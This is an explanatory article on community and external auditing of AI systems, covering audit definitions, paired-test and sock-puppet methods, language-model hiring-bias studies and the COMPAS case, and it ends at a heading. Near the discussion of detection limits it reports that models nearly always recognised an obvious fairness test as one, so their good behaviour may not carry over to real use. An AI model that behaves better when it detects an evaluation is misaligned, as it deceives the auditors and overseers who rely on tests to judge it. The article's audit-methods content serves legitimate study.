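# Community and External Auditing of AI Systems

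## What an AI audit is and who carries one out

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It produces findings that other people can use. The company or public body being audited is called the auditee. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety but newer in AI, where the people who do them, including university researchers, consulting firms and government testers, disagree about what counts as an audit.

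*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and communicating the result to the people concerned. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to assessments that examine a specific target and aim at accountability. This definition excludes a paper that measures bias in a toy model its authors trained, but it can include a newspaper's investigation of a real product, even if the reporters never call it an audit.

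Evaluation, verification and red teaming can be confused with auditing. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by scoring its answers to a set of medical questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit may include both. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can find and fix its faults. Unlike an audit, it can be useful without an agreed standard to compare the system with.

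Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit or certificate gives to people who cannot check a system themselves. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four UK regulators warned that an audit yields only advice if there are no commonly agreed standards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "assurance" to mean an activity. In that paper, an assurance professional examines how a team built a system as well as what the system does, returns at several points in the system's life and helps to improve it. The paper describes an audit as one large part of this work, usually done after release and more punitive in spirit.

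### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

The auditee's own staff carry out an internal audit, while outsiders carry out an external one. An external audit is commissioned if the outsiders have an agreement with the auditee, whether or not they are paid, and uninvited if they have no agreement.

Writers define "third-party audit" differently. Academics often reserve the term for uninvited audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) does this, and calls a contractor's audit "second-party". Legislators tend to use the term differently. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer itself retains the auditor,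 which makes the audit second-party in the academic sense. The version that the bill's first chamber passed allows the developer to pay the auditor, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Birhane and colleagues call every contracted auditor "internal", including the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party.

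Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, marketed a peer-reviewed study of its software as a third-party audit. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Readers learn more by asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and who controlled publication than by relying on the term "third-party audit".

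### Three things an auditor can examine

An auditor may examine a model, a deployed system with its users, or the organisation that runs it. Mökander and colleagues propose auditing large language models at all three levels, with the results of each audit informing the others. A model audit takes place after initial training and before release. It can reveal the model's general tendencies, but nobody yet knows everything people will use the model for.

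A deployed system includes more than its model. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), notes in an audit checklist that one product may contain several AI systems, and one system several algorithms. People are also part of the system. In an example from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a supermarket uses cameras to estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol, and what happens to the customer also depends on whether a member of staff reviews the estimate.

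An audit of the organisation covers security, record-keeping and who has the power to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the most advanced developers cannot skip this kind of audit, because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. They also warn against judging a whole company by a test of one component.

### One audit from start to finish

An imaginary warehouse company receives 400 applications for a batch of jobs. It uses software it bought to score each application, and its recruiters interview the top scorers. An outside auditor wants to know whether the software treats men and women alike. Someone had to suspect a problem before that question arose, and Birhane and colleagues count this discovery of possible harms as a separate stage.

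The auditor first chooses criteria. "Is the tool biased?" is too vague to test. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest asking whether a system breaks a specific provision of a law. Our auditor adopts the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. However, the rule does not test whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. The ethics consultant Reid Blackman also told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a tool cannot satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so choosing between definitions is an ethical decision.

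An audit's scope limits what it can find. If the auditor of a hiring tool examines only its scores, the audit will miss recruiters who pass over high-scoring women. HireVue, which sells software for assessing candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of just one of its assessments. Raji and colleagues note that the audit included no independent evaluation of the company's data or models.

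The auditor needs access to past applications, scores and interview decisions, and perhaps to the software itself. The vendor may refuse, or it may cooperate but choose what the auditor sees, which is harder to detect. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations in its monitoring work, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

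As an example of the test, suppose 200 men and 200 women applied, and the tool shortlisted 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the tool fails. The calculation is easy, but the data can make its result unreliable. In a group of five applicants, one person's result moves the selection rate by 20 percentage points, and old applications may not resemble next year's. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also observes that a test of outputs generally does not show why a gap exists or how to close it.

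The auditor should therefore report only that, with this version of the tool and these applicants, women reached the shortlist at 70% of the men's rate. If the vendor retrains the model a week later, the figure may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to stop treating it as valid once those conditions change.

Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the auditor can only recommend changes, and the vendor and employer decide what to do. The vendor could repair the tool, or the employer could stop using it. They could also blame each other, with the vendor citing careless use and the employer citing a faulty product.

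Publication is the last stage, and the audited organization often controls it. HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its audit report. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review advises employers to begin every significant audit with counsel and to claim legal privilege where appropriate, which can keep the findings from the public. Published audits can also mislead. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, warns that companies can game a carelessly designed audit.

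### The kinds of auditor

Birhane and colleagues mapped the field by reviewing 341 academic audit papers from 2018 to 2022 along with the public documents of auditors outside universities. With the newer evaluators of advanced models added, the main kinds are these:

- Academics test products, datasets and public services, mostly uninvited and sometimes together with the company concerned. They aim at publication, and the practical effect of their work is often unclear when it appears.
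- Newsrooms combine data analysis with interviews and documents. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to learn how TikTok chooses videos.
- Campaign groups, and law firms that work with them, investigate on behalf of people who have suffered harm. They use public-records requests and lawsuits as well as tests.
- Users notice faults in everyday use and report them, alone or as volunteers in an organised project. Twitter's users spotted bias in the way it cropped photographs before the company offered prizes for evidence of it.
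- Commercial firms range from specialists such as ORCAA and BABL AI to the large accounting and consulting houses, and work mainly on commission. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field that traditional auditors, standard-setting and venture capital largely drive.
- Nonprofit model evaluators, such as METR, examine the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often by agreement with the developer.
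- Government institutes do similar tests with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Regulators are a separate case, since many can demand data and code by law.

### What auditors reported in 2022

The field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues was the first broad attempt to count AI auditors and ask about their work. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed 10 leading figures, and then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 responses, only 56 came from people who had worked on an audit themselves, and many questions received fewer than 50 answers. Most respondents worked in the United States or Europe. The survey's percentages are best read as describing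 the experience of a few dozen early practitioners.

Eighty percent of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. The biggest obstacles were cost and getting companies to agree to an audit. Several interviewees attributed companies' reluctance to lawyers, who preferred that a company not know about discrimination it might have to answer for.

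Methods varied widely, and only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked accuracy and the quality of training data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Although 82% of respondents wanted the law to require some disclosure of results, only four of the 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for documentation supplied a link to any results. Many cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

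Nearly everyone, 95%, wanted mandatory audits, although 53% would have limited them to high-stakes systems and 42% would have covered every system. The researchers made six recommendations:

1. Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of the key findings so that peers can review them.
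4. Take account of real-world harm, with standard ways to report it and respond.
5. Involve the people most likely to suffer harm.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

The first four recommendations had wide support, but accreditation did not, and 75 respondents ranked it last among the regulatory options. The researchers saw a risk of it becoming a rubber stamp or shutting out journalists and community groups. Legislators in some places have since taken up the first recommendation. New York City's rules for hiring tools have been in force since 2023, and Illinois's annual audits are due from 2028.

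### The case for supporting outsiders

Raji and colleagues, in a paper published the same year, considered mandates alone insufficient. They observed that uninvited investigators had uncovered some of the most striking cases of algorithmic harm, while lawmakers were writing rules for audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. Official testers had also missed problems, and the US standards agency's regular test of face-recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had exposed them.

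To see what outside auditors of AI would need, they compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including company accounts, organic food and nursing homes. Every scheme gave its auditors some access to confidential information, and there was always an accreditation scheme where the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor. Uninvited AI auditors had neither access nor accreditation, and some faced legal threats from the companies they studied. They also argue that a "third-party" audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not act on the results.

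They propose several kinds of support. A national incident-reporting system would help auditors decide where to look. An oversight board would set rules on independence and vet auditors before they get access to companies' systems. That access could be through a controlled connection that protects trade secrets. Accreditation would be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. A register would hold the results of every audit, at least in summary, so that a company could not hide unfavorable results.

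The evidence for these measures comes from other industries and is mixed. Complaints about nursing homes predicted what later inspections found, but residents of poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems in their streets, so a reporting system can miss the people who have the most problems to report. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Studies of occupational licensing show no clear gain in quality. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is incomplete and that the measures may work only in combination, since access is of little use to an auditor who is not independent.

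Later writers disagree about which kind of auditing to prioritise. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders who rely on public information often cannot see enough to judge the risks of the most advanced systems. They would build up a profession of auditors who get deep access through agreements with developers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that policy debates about testing before release focus on company staff and contractors and overlook independent evaluators, who are more numerous, more varied and quick to respond to new problems. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the fault. An outsider who sends the warehouse company matched applications could discover that its tool marks women down, but someone would have to read the company's records to learn that managers had known for a year and done nothing.

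## How outsiders test a system they do not control

Sending matched applications is a much older idea than AI auditing. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed a test for racial discrimination by landlords, in which similar people of different races asked about the same homes. Other researchers later tested employers by sending them equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) applied this method to 9,220 job openings. Résumés make a cleaner test than actors because two actors always differ in more than race, and an actor who expects discrimination may behave in a way that provokes it.

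In *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting housing discrimination tests to online platforms. Most of their designs need only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. They pointed out that the housing tests estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually concerns one named company, which is likely to resist. Both kinds of test deceive their target and waste some of its time. Researchers have accepted this for housing and jobs because the evidence is so important, and Sandvig and colleagues argue that a platform's computer time deserves no more protection than a landlord's time.

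### Five ways to collect the evidence

A code audit means reading the program. SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, often listed the airline's own flights above shorter and cheaper ones, and in 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. An auditor can learn from code and documents what the designers meant a system to do, but its effects are harder to determine, because no programmer writes a line telling the system to discriminate and the outcome depends on the data as much as on the program. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adds that engineers at large companies rarely understand every part of their own platform. Publishing code can also help spammers, so Reddit, which had released most of its code, withheld the part that protected its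 voting system from manipulation.

A user audit asks people what a system showed them, without testing the system directly. It can describe the experience of real users, including problems that a researcher would not think to look for. But people may misremember, and Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared what people reported with what they had done. Data donation avoids this problem because users share a record of what a system showed or decided about them. They can save this record with a browser extension or use their right under European privacy law to request their data from the company. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) reports that Zannettou and colleagues analysed records from 347 TikTok users and found that likes and follows quickly narrowed what people saw. However, volunteers may not resemble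 other users, and neither surveys nor donated data can easily establish causes. If women see fewer adverts for engineering jobs, the platform may be using their sex, their past searches or something else that differs between women and men.

A scraping audit uses a script to request pages or search results and save them. It suits descriptive questions, such as how often a search engine puts its own services at the top. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix's category pages one after another and counted 76,897 genres of film. A small change in page layout can break the script, and companies may block it or threaten its author with legal action. A simple script has no history as a user, so it reveals little about personalised results. Some platforms offer an application programming interface (API), an official way for programs to request data. Using an API saves work, but the company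 decides what data it returns. Auditors can compare that data with what test accounts see on the screen, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) did for TikTok and Instagram.

Sock-puppet accounts imitate users. Researchers choose each account's traits and actions, then record what the platform shows it. Because they can change one thing and hold the rest constant, they can identify what caused a difference, which is rarely possible with surveys or scraping. The accounts can also stand in for people who are hard to recruit or who would not want to discuss their health or income. But the imitation is imperfect, and Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, note that the accounts become expensive when a platform requires a phone number for each one.

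In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers follow the researchers' instructions, for example by typing the same search into their own browsers in different countries and saving the results. The testers and their locations are real, but testers also differ in ways that nobody records, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in results to one trait. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five audit designs, partly because US law on computer misuse seemed less likely to apply to a hired person than to a script. They were too pessimistic about sock puppets, which they doubted would be workable in many important cases because of the same legal risk. In Jack Bandy's 2021 review, as summarised by Harpenau and colleagues, scraping was the most common method, followed by crowdsourcing and sock puppets.

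### Choosing a design to suit the risk

Auditors need to choose which study to run as well as how to collect data. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) sort audits by purpose in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The review began with 300 studies and distinguishes four designs.

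| Study design | Question it answers | A risk it suits | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Is there a harm that nobody has yet described? | A video app leads teenagers towards videos about eating disorders | Users' reports, interviews, journalists' tests |
| Reverse engineering | Which inputs change what the system does? | A platform uses a trait to target adverts without saying so | Controlled tests that vary one input at a time |
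| Interface design | Does the layout encourage harmful behaviour? | A comment section rewards provocation | Expert review, interviews, watching people use the page |
| Risk-measuring | How large is a known harm, and does the algorithm add to it? | A site recommends conspiracy videos to people who have watched some | Experiments with accounts, or statistics on past data |

The findings of one study can help auditors design another. Boeker and Urman used twin accounts to test what shapes TikTok's feed and found that following another account had the strongest influence. An auditor measuring how often the feed shows teenagers harmful videos therefore knows to keep follows the same across the test accounts.

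Comparing paired accounts does little to reveal some risks. Munn and colleagues studied YouTube's comment section, where a downvote did not cancel an upvote and the comments with the most engagement rose to the top, which made provocative comments more visible. Two accounts with different profiles would encounter the same design, so comparing them would miss the problem.

Panigutti and colleagues recommend that auditors running experiments plan what they will measure and vary, and control for anything else that could explain a difference. They also recommend a baseline, such as accounts that do nothing, to estimate how much the results vary at random. Their review covers only published work, so it leaves out the tests that platforms run on themselves.

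### A paired test worked through

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 matched pairs of applications to a hiring system. Within each pair, candidates A and B differ only in name. The auditor varies which goes first and records each decision. The system selects only A in 90 pairs and only B in 50. In the other 860 pairs, it selects both or rejects both.

The 860 pairs cancel out when the auditor compares the two selection rates, so the gap is (90 − 50)/1,000, or 4 percentage points in A's favour.

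A different 1,000 pairs would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also needs a margin of error. If b is the number of pairs in which only A succeeds, c the number in which only B does, and n the total number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here that is √(140 − 1.6)/1,000, or about 1.18 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 6.3 points. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

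The auditor can use McNemar's test to check whether chance alone could explain the imbalance. If the name made no difference, a split decision would be as likely to favor A as B, and the 140 split pairs would divide roughly 70 to 70. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of split pairs favoring each name. Here it is 1,600/140, or about 11.4. Chance would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value as high as 11.4 in fewer than one in 1,000. The auditor can be fairly confident that the names affected the decisions.

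With a 4-point gap, B's relative disadvantage depends on how often the system selected both candidates in a pair. If it selected both in 210 pairs, the selection rates are 30% and 26%, and the impact ratio is 0.87. If it selected both in 10 pairs, the rates are 10% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.60. The first result would pass the four-fifths rule and the second would fail it, although the gap and McNemar's statistic are identical.

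We also do not learn why the system favored B in 50 pairs. It may favor B for certain jobs, or its answers may vary at random. The auditor can estimate the random variation by submitting some applications twice with nothing changed.

The test also reveals little about how the tool treats real male and female applicants. Suppose A has a man's name and B a woman's, and the tool marks down anyone with a career break. Women may take more breaks, but A and B are matched to have the same work history, so the test would not detect the harm.

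### What paired tests have found in language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test of this kind on 14 language models from eight providers. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job adverts, giving 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time, and asked it to answer yes or no to offering the candidate a telephone interview.

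GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 points (interval 1.82 to 2.43). For comparison, a large field experiment on human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points within firms. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, though two of those nine results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models.

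A gap near zero can still hide many split decisions. GPT-oss-120b chose only the white candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. These nearly cancel out, but the model treated the candidates differently in nearly 12% of pairs. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero and assumed the answers were repeatable. Others have found that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. Without repeated prompts, no one can tell how many of the split decisions came from the names.

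An audit of salary estimates found a gender gap in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each of two genders in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

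Both audits tested GPT-4o-mini. When Gao and colleagues had it choose whom to interview, it selected women 1.85 percentage points more often than men. When Keita and colleagues had it act as an ordinary recruiter and estimate the candidate's salary, its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version. The different questions may explain the reversal, but so may the résumés. The salary study changed more than the name, also using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where this effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the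 original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

Auditors have to choose how to signal gender or race to a model, and the choice affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of signalling race and found that they were not interchangeable.

A third audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no significant differences in its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups after correction for the number of tests. The researchers sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. Black job applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage that an earlier study of charitable aid had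 reported. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was about as large as, or larger than, any demographic effect the researchers measured.

These results are compatible, since the models, questions and cues all differed. But they are little help to an employer deciding whether a product is fair. The employer would need a test of the version it uses, with its own instructions and the kind of decision it asks the model to make.

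### A sock-puppet audit worked through

Recommender systems need a different approach because what they show depends on the user's past behavior. Yan and Wu studied whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video. They chose videos about the 2024 US presidential election from politically neutral channels. Under each video, at least a quarter of the sampled comments leaned left and at least a quarter leaned right.

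The researchers created 25 TikTok accounts: ten meant to look left-wing, ten meant to look right-wing, and five controls with no viewing history. In a pilot, watching partisan videos alone had not changed what TikTok recommended, so they made each partisan account search for five channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each. The accounts repeated this for three days.

Next they checked whether the training had worked. They collected about 60 recommendations per account without playing the videos, since watching them could have changed later recommendations. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the opposite one. After some accounts received extra training, 17 of the 20 passed, nine on the left and eight on the right. Among the left-wing accounts that passed, 45% of recommendations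 leaned left and 5% leaned right.

The 17 accounts and the five controls then opened the same videos, and a script saved the comments in the order they appeared. It worked for 65 videos. The researchers compared the top ten comments for every pair of accounts in two ways:

- Jaccard distance measures how far two sets of comments differ. It is one minus the number of comments that both accounts saw, divided by the number that at least one of them saw. If two accounts share nine of their ten comments, the distance is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18.
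- An edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one ordered list into the other. It therefore also picks up differences in ranking.

Two accounts can see different comments without any political personalisation, because platforms' results vary anyway. The researchers needed to know whether a left-wing account differed more from a right-wing account than from another left-wing one. For each video they ranked all the distances from smallest to largest and calculated

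R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) / (N(N − 1)/4),

where N is the number of accounts. R is near zero if accounts on opposite sides differ no more than accounts on the same side, and it reaches 1 if every difference between the groups is larger than every difference within them. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the lists 1,000 times and recalculated R.

The accounts saw almost the same sets of comments. The average Jaccard distance was below 0.08 for every video, which means that most pairs of accounts saw exactly the same ten. The order varied more, and R for the ordering was above 0.25 on more than a quarter of the videos. Left-wing and right-wing accounts differed most where one side dominated the discussion.

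It is much less clear whether TikTok places comments higher when the user is likely to agree with them. Only five of the strongly reordered videos had enough comments from both sides to test this, and all five came from one channel. On some of them, right-wing accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, but the pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent. The findings also concern people who actively search for partisan channels. The pilot suggests that people who only watch what appears may get less personalisation.

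Other teams reduce noise in different ways. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) ran several copies of each automated browser with identical settings. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next.

### What can make a result misleading

A company can change a model or a ranking system without telling anyone, and an outsider may not notice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got significantly different results. Even during this short project, the researchers had to keep adapting their code as the platform changed. They could not attribute every difference to changes at TikTok, because some of the original papers described their methods too briefly to replicate.

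Test users can be unrealistic too. Most sock puppets follow a fixed script, which few people do. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) instead uses language models to run the accounts, so it can imitate many more kinds of user. But these accounts may reproduce the model's own patterns of behavior, so auditors still need to check them against real people.

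Auditors of chatbots have to choose between the API and the product the public uses. The API is easier to automate but may lack features that matter. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) used the websites of five commercial chatbots to audit privacy risks from their long-term memory, because the APIs did not include it. The researchers logged in by hand, solved the tests meant to keep out bots, and then let a program type the prompts and save the replies.

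Making many comparisons produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 36 independent tests of an unbiased system at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look significant by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 84%. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, as Gao and colleagues did when they lowered theirs from 0.05 to 0.0036 for 14 models. The stricter threshold makes small but real effects harder to detect. Auditors should also fix their main comparison before collecting data, so that they cannot pick the most striking one afterwards.

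A test that finds no bias may have missed gaps too small for it to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their method could detect by planting artificial gaps in their data. When they planted a gap of 0.50 in the medical rankings, the method measured 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They do not treat their results as proof that the models are fair. They also found that models nearly always recognised an obvious fairness test as one, so good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

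Auditors have tested systems in some places far more than in others. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), a systematic review, found that research concentrated on Western countries, particularly the United States, and relied disproportionately on English. Findings from New York may not apply to someone who watches YouTube in Kyrgyz. To find out what the site recommends in Kyrgyzstan, the *Empire Amplifier* researchers set their browsers to Kyrgyz and ran them on machines there.

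## Public-interest auditors and what their findings changed

An uninvited auditor has no client to pay for the work. ProPublica and The Markup, two American newsrooms, rely on foundations and private donors, according to Birhane and colleagues. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, appeals for donations. Eticas, a firm in Barcelona, earns money from audits that clients commission.

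ProPublica and The Markup often start from a reader's tip, so they mostly investigate systems already in use. They build many of their own tools for collecting and analysing data. To study how Amazon ranks products, The Markup trained a model to predict where each product would appear. In its Citizen Browser project, reporters studied discriminatory advertising using data donated by Facebook users.

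Lighthouse Reports, a European newsroom, specialises in government systems and usually publishes with partners. By 2025 it had been investigating welfare-fraud algorithms for four years, in five countries. It tries to obtain a system's training data, model file and code, and in one earlier investigation it tried for two years to get them.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, mainly audits recommender systems and has begun to examine generative AI. It prioritizes elections, partly because EU law on platforms and AI gives it a way to press for changes on election issues. It collects evidence automatically, including on mobile phones, and releases its tools as free software. It also shares its expertise with campaigners, lawyers and journalists.

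AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, studies how companies and public bodies use algorithms. Amnesty International drew on work by AlgorithmWatch and Lighthouse when it investigated Denmark's welfare algorithms between 2022 and 2024. In an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty reports that the contractor NNIT gave no further details of its contracts, citing confidentiality.

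Eticas calls its uninvited work "adversarial auditing". A researcher there explained the steps in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing*. The auditors choose a system that affects many people and that they can access, perhaps through its public website or people it has harmed. They study its legal and social setting, form a hypothesis, and contact both the company and the affected community. If they can lawfully get enough data, they design the tests and finish by proposing remedies.

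One such audit covered the ride-hailing apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain. Eticas reported that their prices appeared to move together on some important city routes, which suggested indirect price-fixing. Cabify denied this and said the competition authority had established in 2020 that it did not set prices with other firms. Eticas carried out the audit with two organisations from the taxi sector, which competes with the apps. This is a reason to want to see the data, though it does not make the findings wrong. Eticas said that companies usually ignored it when it contacted them before an audit, and that none had opened its code in response to a published audit.

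### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe, calculated each defendant's score from 137 questions, answered by defendants or filled in from criminal records, but kept the formula secret. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

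ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters worked without that formula. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had a matching error. The reporters counted someone as reoffending if a new crime led to a jail booking within two years.

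COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. These are their results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (higher scores among those who did not reoffend) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
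| False negative rate (low scores among those who reoffended) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision (reoffenders among those with higher scores) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people with one reoffended in each group. Both analyses involved the same mistakes, the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had higher scores but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these counts by the number of people in each group who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure depends on dividing them by the number in each group with higher scores.

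Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two measures conflict. For any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the precision and FNR is the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both Black and white defendants. Out of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool flags about 332 of them. For its precision to be 60%, it must also flag about 221 of the 490 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45%. Out of 1,000 white defendants, 390 reoffend and the tool flags about 254 of them, so it must also flag about 169 of the other 610, a false positive rate of 28%. Unless the tool's predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend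 at the same rate, no redesign can equalise precision, false negative rates and false positive rates across the two groups.

The newsroom and the vendor could both be right about the numbers. They disagreed about which kind of error matters, and that depends on how officials use the score. If a higher score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended receive the harsher penalty more often in one group than in another.

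Some critics objected that a cut-off score of 4 was too low. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the imbalance grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had failed to apply a cut-off date properly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

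The data are also limited because they record arrests, and some offenders are never caught. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the reoffending rates that both sides in the dispute relied on are distorted.

ProPublica published its data, which let Chouldechova and Barenstein check its work. Birhane and colleagues credit ProPublica's investigation with setting the precedent for algorithm auditing.

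### Gender Shades and the companies it named

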